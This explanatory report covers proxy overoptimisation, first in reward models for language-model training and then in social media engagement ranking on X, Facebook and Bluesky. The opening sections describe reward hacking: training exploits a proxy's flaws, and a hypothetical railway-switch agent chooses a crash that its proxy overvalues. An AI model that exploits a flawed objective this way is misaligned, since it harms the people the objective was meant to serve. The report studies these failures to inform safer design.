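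The gold score can also fall when methods without a separate reward model train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of value. Correcting the objective for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that training also exploited other flaws.

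Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed values and prove that

gain in value ≤ σ × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of values, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More data raises this limit only if the data term is smaller than *K*. In that case, raising *K* does not raise the limit and may expose the policy to the proxy's errors. *K* should therefore grow with the logarithm of *M*, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase.

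In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the best achievable gold score closely followed √(log *M*) as the number of comparisons, *M*, rose from 600 to 300,000. This 500-fold increase in data raises √(log *M*) by only about 40%. The rule also fitted well when label noise reversed about a third of the comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies.

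In both sets of experiments, the gold model is only a proxy for people. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up omits any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, such as when raters choose answers that only appear to be good. The measured losses therefore exclude any caused by such a mismatch.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can predict the point at which a proxy will break down, and that harmful overoptimisation is plausibly the default. Gao and colleagues did predict where true value would peak for proxy models of different sizes, but they had a gold model to measure it. Developers who regularly collect fresh human judgements could at least notice when the proxy score starts to diverge from them. The paper's argument is stronger when nobody is measuring the value, or when a failure would be too sudden or severe to correct afterwards.

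### Proxies that agree almost everywhere

A developer might try to avoid these problems by checking that a proxy agrees with people in nearly every case. Cross and colleagues ask what this check guarantees if a system optimises the proxy without limit. They call a proxy catastrophic if enough optimisation, by any method, drives the expected value for people to its lowest possible level.

The paper's first model has a finite number of states of the world, each with a value between 0 and 1. A proxy passes the check if it disagrees with people on no more than a share β of the states. If people regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β allows even one disagreement. One such proxy matches people's values on every state except the worst, which it gives a value of 1.

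Cross and colleagues use the example of an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. Each switch can send its train straight on or make it turn, and the trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

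The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings, but always chooses the crash. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a catastrophic proxy could agree with people on all but one of them. A random check would almost certainly miss the exception, but a strong optimiser would find it by searching for the highest score.

The check is more reliable if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst one, since otherwise some method of optimisation could settle on a perfect state. If people assign at least three different values and regard *k* states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least *k* + 1 states. If half of the million railway settings were perfect, the proxy would have to be wrong about at least 500,001 settings.

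The second model has continuously varying states, and its check requires the proxy to come within a chosen tolerance of people's values in all but a small share of sampled cases. However small the tolerance and the share are, some catastrophic proxy passes, because it follows people's values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state.

A guarantee covering every state would be much stronger. If the proxy were never wrong by more than 0.01, the state with the highest proxy score could be at most 0.02 worse than the best state. But sampling cannot establish such a guarantee, because a narrow enough spike in the error can fall between the samples.

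Optimising a proxy can also have catastrophic, or at least very bad, results without any spike. Cross and colleagues consider proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates than people do. Suppose people value 2*a* + *b*, the agent maximises *a* + 2*b*, and the budget is *a* + *b* ≤ 10. People would choose *a* = 10 and *b* = 0, which is worth 20 to them. The agent chooses *a* = 0 and *b* = 10, which is worth only 10 to them, even though its objective rewards both attributes.

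Such an agent always ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where nothing can increase without something else decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that for any point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind leads there, so the possible damage depends on how bad the frontier's worst point is. For the restaurant agent, the frontier extends to zero customer satisfaction. An agent like this could reach the worst of all possible states only if that state were on the frontier, which would require an oddly shaped set of options.

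These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spike in their proof as not particularly natural. Training may favour simpler functions, which would make an isolated spike at the worst possible state unlikely. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that a real reward model wildly overrated and did not find any, which is a small piece of evidence for this. Proxies that trade attributes off at the wrong rate seem much more likely in practice, because a designer only has to choose a poor weight.

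Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a highly capable system will probably cause a catastrophe if it optimises almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes. Under these conditions, a safe objective would need an impractically large amount of information about what people want. To estimate the risk for a real system, researchers would need to know which errors its training tends to produce and whether its optimisation is strong enough to find them.

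## How engagement ranking works and where it departs from what users want

Outsiders can examine a proxy objective used in a social media feed because X (formerly Twitter) has published its ranking formula. In August 2026, it released the code that ranks posts in For You, its default feed, along with the weight on each predicted user response. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to stop people using the code to evade them. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out that outsiders cannot check whether the live feed runs the published code.

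### From thousands of posts to thirty-five

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, follows what happens when someone opens the app:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as the chance that this user will like it, reply to it or report it, and how many seconds they will spend on it.
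3. The ranking formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. The system adjusts the totals, keeps the 50 highest-ranked posts and shows 35 of them. The other 15 are spares, in case later checks remove some posts.

A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives the main negative weights as −31 for blocking the author, −43 for tapping "not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for reporting the post.

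The formula multiplies its weights by the predicted probabilities of likes and reports, not by the number a post has already received. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to make any difference. Many users missed this when they divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

Suppose the formula compares a political taunt from a stranger with a holiday photo from someone the user follows. The weights below are X's, but the predictions are invented.

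| Predicted response | Weight | Taunt | Adds | Photo | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.010 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 3% | 0.150 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 10 | 0.040 | 10 | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Total | | | 0.157 | | 0.072 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the taunt scores more than twice as high because it is more likely to provoke a reply.

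X then adjusts these totals. It multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, which reduces the taunt to 0.118 but still leaves it ahead. But if the user and the photographer follow each other, the weight on a reply to the photo rises from 5 to 20, and the photo comes first with a score of 0.147. The photo would also come first without this bonus if the taunt's predicted chance of "not interested" were 0.25% instead of 0.1%. Other adjustments reduce the scores of repeated posts by one author, favour variety and give a few little-seen posts a trial. The formula therefore includes some things besides engagement, but only those X's staff chose to add.

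Platforms usually test a change to the formula on a random group of users before launching it. They compare this group with other users on measures such as time spent and retention (whether people come back). Bakhshi and colleagues tested their survey-based signal this way for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 percentage points, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 points. Such tests put optimisation pressure on the formula itself, because a company that keeps only the changes that increase time spent will shift the formula's weights towards whatever increases it, even if the formula has no term for time spent.

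The weights also change often. When Twitter first published a formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, and that the company had already revised the weights once since the release. Mick, a user who reads each new version of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the weight on "not interested" had grown to −55.72. But the weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708, so "not interested" counted about 79 times as much as a like, down from 86 times in August.

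X had also begun to label posts that push people to reply. According to the code, predicted replies to these posts no longer count towards their score, though Mick could not confirm that the change was live.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A platform that wanted only to make its users happy might still serve them badly if it could observe only how long they stayed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains this by modelling each user as an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and the model counts only the reflective self's utility as the user's.

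The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done instead in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness, as with crisps that people keep eating after they have had enough.

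A session has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is interested. It loses interest after each item with probability 1 − *q*, so this part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W*. In the second part, the reflective self has had enough, but each item may still draw the user on to another. The user sees one extra item with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) extra items. Each of these costs the user *W* and gives nothing back. Therefore

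expected engagement = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Take *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, and suppose the platform is considering two changes to its content.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present content | 0.900 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
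| More moreish | 0.900 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0.8 | 19 | 11 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 14 items to 19, but one nearly eliminates the user's benefit and the other nearly doubles it. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. It would also miss an improvement in the items themselves, since raising *v* from 2 to 3 would increase utility from 6 to 16 but leave the session at 14 items.

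If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions lengthen until *p* reaches about 0.91, where the user views 20 items and gains nothing overall. Above that, the reflective self stops opening the app, and engagement drops from its peak straight to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only *p* varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

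Moreish content can also be more valuable to the user. Suppose *q* stays at 0.9 and an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. Engagement and utility then rise together until *p* is about 0.68, when the user views 12 items and has a utility of 14.7. After that, utility falls while engagement keeps growing, to a maximum of about 30 items, where utility is again zero. A platform that compared engagement with satisfaction early on, while *p* was still below 0.68, would find them rising together.

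Some evidence suggests that people who struggle to limit their use of a platform are more likely to quit it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a case that 29 state attorneys general brought against Meta, quotes a 2023 internal Instagram presentation. In a survey cited there, 56% of teenage users found it difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times more likely to delete Instagram. The model predicts this pattern, but these teenagers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

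### Users with unusual tastes

Engagement ranking can fail people even if they never choose on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, by Omar Besbes, Yash Kanoria and Akshit Kumar, models users who always choose the option that is best for them. At each visit, the platform shows two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same average value for everyone, say 1. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people, say 9 to one user in ten, and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero.

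Engagement in this model measures whether the user picked something, not how much they gained from it. By the model's formulas, a user with niche tastes who sees two popular items picks one 84% of the time and gets a utility of about 1.9 per visit. If the platform shows the same user two niche items, they pick one almost every time and get a utility of about 9.7. Utility increases fivefold, but engagement rises by less than a fifth because it was already close to its maximum.

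The platform does not know in advance who has niche tastes. To find out, it has to show niche items to everyone, and a user who dislikes them picks something only 76% of the time when one of the two items shown is niche. Besbes and colleagues prove that if few enough people have niche tastes, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item, so the platform never collects the data that would reveal what those people want.

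Their alternative policy starts by showing one popular item and one niche item, then switches to two popular items if the user's choices suggest that they do not care for niche ones. The policy's downside depends on how much the platform values future visits.

| Value of the next visit relative to this one | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
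| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient platform gives up almost no engagement because the trial is short compared with the visits that follow. Average utility rises because people with niche tastes benefit, though everyone else does slightly worse during the trial.

### Three causes of the gap

When a feed neglects something its users value, the platform may be unable to predict it, may predict it but give the prediction no weight in the ranking formula, or may have tried giving it weight and then dropped the change because of a business test. These causes are easy to confuse because the user sees the same feed in each case, but they need different remedies. Better predictions help only if the formula uses them, and a new weight may not last if the company judges it by time spent.

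Meta's research on Facebook Reels provides good evidence that its systems predicted people's interests poorly. Before Meta trained a model on survey answers, it estimated interests with simpler rules, and only 48.3% of the videos these rules identified as matches were correct. The survey model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of the matches it identified were still wrong. It also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4% with the rules.

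Bakhshi and colleagues allowed for such errors by changing a video's score only when their survey model's prediction was fairly confident. They boosted a video if the model predicted a chance above 76% that the user intended to return for more like it, and demoted it if the predicted chance was below 38%. Videos in between kept their original scores.

X's feed looks more like a case in which the objective gives users' values no weight. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism. They then compared posts from the accounts each user followed with posts in that user's For You feed. The For You algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

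The problem was clearest in replies, which people often wrote in anger. Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?* reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but had a disproportionate influence on the feed. The data came from September and October 2024, before the 2026 formula, and the study was observational, so it cannot establish that the weight on replies caused the mismatch. Bonk's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reports that X's former head of product said that the company's prediction of replies had driven ragebait, and that X knew this and changed it.

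Researchers have shown that a feed can take such values into account. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that estimates which values each post expresses and lets users set a weight on each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. The system's estimates were good enough to change the feeds once users had said what they valued and the ranking formula included it. Epstein warns that ranking by stated values could also produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes.

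The two-selves model illustrates how a business test could lead a platform to reject an improvement. Suppose a platform already uses the more moreish content in the table, and a designer proposes going back to the original. Utility would rise from 1 to 6, but sessions would shorten from 19 items to 14. A test of time spent would show a 26% loss. A test of retention might show no change, since the user keeps opening the app either way.

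Business measures can also influence which survey question a company uses. Bakhshi and colleagues predicted whether users would return the next day, and adding a question about coming back for similar posts raised their accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth people's time left accuracy at 78%, and asking whether it matched their interests gave 78.2%. A company that chose the question that best predicted retention would drop "worth your time", although that question is arguably closer to what users want from an evening of viewing.

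Meta says that its Reels survey model improved retention in every use it tested and deployed. Users benefit when satisfaction and retention rise together. But such successes are little evidence of how often the two conflict, because a company has less reason to launch or publicise a change that satisfies users but reduces visits.

### Company records and lawsuits

Lawsuits over young people's use of social media have made some internal discussions public. According to the June 2026 court order, Meta needs to maintain or increase its number of users and their engagement to keep up its revenue, substantially all of which came from advertising in 2024. The order quotes an employee who wrote that some users were addicted and added, "I worry that driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive." When lawyers asked Mark Zuckerberg whether Meta knew that problematic use was a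 real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, he answered yes.

These records suggest that Meta knew about the problem. But a company can know from a survey that many teenagers struggle to stop and still be unable to predict which video will keep a particular teenager up past midnight. It would need such predictions to rank videos by regret, but not to limit late-night use.

Plaintiffs argue that Meta knew what would help and rejected it for business reasons. Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* that their filings accuse the company of putting growth before safety. According to TechSpot, plaintiffs claim in one filing that algorithms designed to increase teenagers' engagement spread material tied to eating disorders, that managers gave low priority to safety engineers' attempts to reduce this, and that leaders presented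 inaction as a business necessity. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, a witness who testified to the US Senate in 2023 similarly says that internal review "whittled down" safety features until they were ineffective.

If these accounts are accurate, business tests or something like them overrode users' interests. But the accounts come from one side of a legal dispute, and Meta rejects them. A spokesperson told Scripps News, in a report carried by KGUN 9, that the allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". In court, Meta argued that social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis and that the science is uncertain at best. In 2021, a senator suggested that the company's business model was to keep people looking at its services for longer, and its head of safety replied that this was not how it built its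 products.

The courts have not decided which cause was at work. The June order found only that the parties disputed enough facts to need a trial. The court had also limited the states' harmful-design claims to certain features, such as tools for restricting time spent and filters that alter a person's appearance, and the ranking formula was not among them. It did so partly because federal law protects platforms from some claims. Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to end the trial and settle with 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

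In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) describes a later case in which two teenagers blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people, and Meta says it has been building safety tools for more than a decade.

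Autoplay fits the two-selves model well, since it starts the next video before the reflective self can decide to stop. But a verdict about autoplay would not show how much weight the feed gives to satisfaction. The lawsuits are better evidence of what companies knew and which goals they pursued than of how they ranked individual posts.

### The case for engagement

Engagement has an advantage as a proxy because survey answers are sparse. Bakhshi and colleagues collected only about 64,000 answers to their main question over two months in 18 countries. Most people have never rated a video like the one the system is about to rank, but nearly all have watched or skipped something similar.

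People who answer surveys may also differ from those who ignore them, and researchers can correct for this only partly. Behaviour is harder for users to fake than survey answers, because watching a documentary takes an hour and claiming to love documentaries takes no effort. Creators can still inflate engagement by provoking users, which is why X began to label posts that push for replies. The formula can also use behaviour that expresses displeasure, such as tapping "not interested", so ranking by behaviour need not favour whatever holds attention.

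The best argument for ranking by engagement is that people often choose what they value. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Stated preferences are not always the better guide. Someone who says they want more foreign news but watches cooking videos every evening may enjoy cooking videos, and may have mentioned the news because it sounded respectable. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. They find that revealed preference is a reasonable guide when the user has no impulsive self, since a longer session then means a happier user.

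Kleinberg and colleagues do not propose abandoning engagement. A good host can refill the salad bowl whenever it is empty but should be more careful with the crisps, and a platform similarly has to learn for which content engagement is a good guide to what users want. They show how even a small amount of additional data could help. Surveys may never cover most videos, but a few thousand answers could reveal the kinds of video for which longer viewing tends to go with regret, and the platform could then give viewing time less weight for those kinds.

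## Experiments that compare engagement ranking with other rankings

Researchers have to ask people about the posts they see to find out which content holds their attention without satisfying them. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about tweets from two versions of their own feed. Twitter's algorithm had ranked one version mainly by predicted engagement, while the other showed tweets from accounts the user followed, newest first.

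### Twitter's algorithm and a chronological feed

Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from each version and showed them to the user in random order. For every tweet, users reported which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the tweet expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents.

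Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but this could have been because people choose to follow angry accounts. Comparing the engagement-ranked feed with the chronological feed shows what the algorithm adds beyond the effect of whom people follow.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets.

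| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than a chronological one about 63% of the time, but users would prefer it only about 52% of the time. The difference in anger was larger for political tweets, at 0.75 standard deviations. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 46% were hostile to the author's opponents, compared with 38% of those in the chronological feed.

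The algorithm made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms test their algorithms for their effect on retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back.

### What users' slight preference implies

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than an unranked feed of the newest tweets from people they followed, which limits the claim that engagement ranking neglects what users want. Engagement was therefore a proxy that correlated weakly with their stated preferences, and something else in the feed must have made up for the less popular political tweets.

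But a chronological feed also ignores what users think of individual tweets, so it is a weak baseline. Measured from that baseline, what Neth calls the actual proxy loss was slightly negative, since users gained a little. The ideal proxy loss is a better measure of neglect because it compares the algorithm's feed with the best one available. Ranking the same twenty tweets by users' own answers would have served them at least as well as the algorithm did.

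The gain in ratings was also small, although Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, likewise found that moving people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement. Someone who judged satisfaction by engagement alone could miss that users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

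### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on users' answers would have contained. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random.

The tweets in this feed were happier than those in the algorithm's feed, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other political side, and the drop in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People who dislike insults about their own party may be quite happy to read insults about the other one. Readers' views of their opponents did not differ significantly between the two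 feeds.

Although the engagement algorithm showed users hostile tweets, about 16% of its political tweets came from the opposing side, compared with 11% in the chronological feed.

When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' own ratings, many tweets tied, because twenty tweets had only three possible scores. They tried breaking these ties by placing less hostile tweets first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side. The ranking was no worse by users' ratings, because tweets they wanted still ranked above tweets they did not want.

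Milli and colleagues built these feeds after the survey as an exploratory analysis, and nobody used them. The pool of twenty tweets was also narrow, since the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

### What happens when people see fewer toxic posts

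Toxic posts might cause engagement, or they might only appear alongside other things that cause it. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this by recruiting 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid posts and comments for six weeks if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would call them toxic. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen.

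Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%, and the number of adverts people saw there fell by 27%. Time on Twitter did not change detectably. Participants spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other websites, mostly social media such as Reddit. Their own posts became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote.

A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose advertising revenue, while other people and sites get part of the benefit. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) points out that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which would make such a change hard for a team to defend.

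If people's behaviour reveals what is good for them, the lower usage suggests that hiding toxic posts made them worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this inference in a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to click through to the comments, although this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers then asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in future.

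There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, which suggests that reading it made them worse off. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount they wanted. People found the hateful post less entertaining than the neutral one, but they found the post with swearing more entertaining than its neutral counterpart. Clicks therefore did not distinguish a post that people would rather avoid from one they enjoyed. The hateful post resembles the moreish content in the two-selves model, but a feed that penalised all toxic posts equally would also remove some that people like.

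### Giving extreme users less influence

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social media platform that lets outsiders build feeds, so William Brady and colleagues could write the engagement algorithm themselves. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,000 users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one they called "diversified extremity".

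The engagement-based feed contained more toxic and emotional political content than the chronological feed. The largest increases were in moral outrage and political content, at about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement-based feed also thought people in their network were more hostile to the other party, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from those of other participants.

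The diversified feed consistently showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more.

Published descriptions of the diversified feed differ on whether it ranked posts by their content. According to Northwestern University, it demoted very frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive dialogue more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes a feed that only reduced the influence of extreme users and made no judgement about content. People saw fewer toxic posts, which is unsurprising if the algorithm demoted those posts directly but would otherwise be a by-product of giving ordinary users more visibility.

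Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement algorithm was an imitation built by researchers, without the years of testing that companies use to refine theirs. It might therefore be harder to design a ranking that users enjoy more than a commercial feed.

### Moving partisan hostility down the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the live feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Affective polarisation is hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters, rather than disagreement about policy. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices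 and opposition to working with the other party, and a post with at least four of them counted as hostile.

A browser extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week. For another group, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds. Afterwards, people rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

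People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. Those who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

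The 2024 version reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an account of the published paper, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked slightly fewer posts. Any loss of engagement was therefore probably small.

One finding in the earlier version helps explain why. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. About a third of the political posts people saw before the intervention were hostile. An engagement formula could therefore bring hostile posts into a feed by favouring political posts, even if it didn't favour hostile ones over moderate ones. In that case, replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones should reduce engagement only slightly.

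### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

Besides demoting bad posts, a platform can make its feed less divisive with bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that appeal to people on different sides. Suppose 90% of Democrats but 10% of Republicans would value post A, while 48% of each party would value post B. If the parties are the same size, ranking by average approval puts A first, by 50% to 48%. A bridging formula that uses the lower of each post's two approval rates puts B first, by 48% to 10%.

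In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of this idea and some alternatives. They randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to a control group or one of five rankers for six months, starting before the 2024 election. They chose three of the rankers through a competition and picked the other two themselves. The last column of the table below gives the effect on an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations.

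| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals hold typically conservative views, or the reverse | Not significant |
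| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party fell by 1.5 degrees, which is about as much as it grows in the United States in two and a half years, on average. The gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. The differences between the rankers were too small to show which was best.

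These effects are small, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives reasons to expect larger ones if a platform adopted the rankers. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who become less polarised tend to share less polarising material, and creators might change what they post if different content ranked well. The experiment could not measure these platform-wide effects.

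Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds, on X. The rise suggests that X's own ranking had not maximised time on the site, and that X could have reduced polarisation without losing any of its users' time. Similarly, in the mathematical model of users with niche tastes, a platform could serve people much better with almost no loss of engagement.

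The Challenge's researchers do not know why X differed from the other sites. X may have ranked posts to increase something other than time spent, such as the replies that its 2026 formula favours. The result also depended on the ranker, since Diverse Approval significantly reduced time spent on X.

### What other signals require

A platform that ranks by survey answers has to predict most of them, because it can survey only a few users. Milli and colleagues didn't need predictions because they asked each user about every tweet, which no platform could do for a whole feed.

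Language models make another kind of signal, an assessment of a post's content, much easier to obtain. The model in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues could assess posts that nobody had yet rated or clicked on, quickly enough to rearrange a live feed with a delay of about three seconds. But it assessed what a post said, not whether reading it was good for a particular person. The researchers also had to choose which eight attitudes to look for and how many of them made a post hostile. Diverse Approval used a language model to predict people's opinions, so it would inherit any mistakes the model made about what average Democrats and Republicans value.

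A signal also helps only if the system has better posts to choose from. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge received the top 30 to 50 items that each platform had selected, so rankers that only reordered posts could not find good ones further down. Rankers that added posts needed their own supply of them. Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people create feeds for Bluesky and related apps.

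A platform could also make better use of the engagement it already records. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which found X's feed at odds with its users' personal values, also compared those values with the ones expressed in posts that users acted on. A correlation of 1 would mean that the values ranked in the same order in both, and a negative correlation would mean that they tended to rank in opposite orders.

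| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

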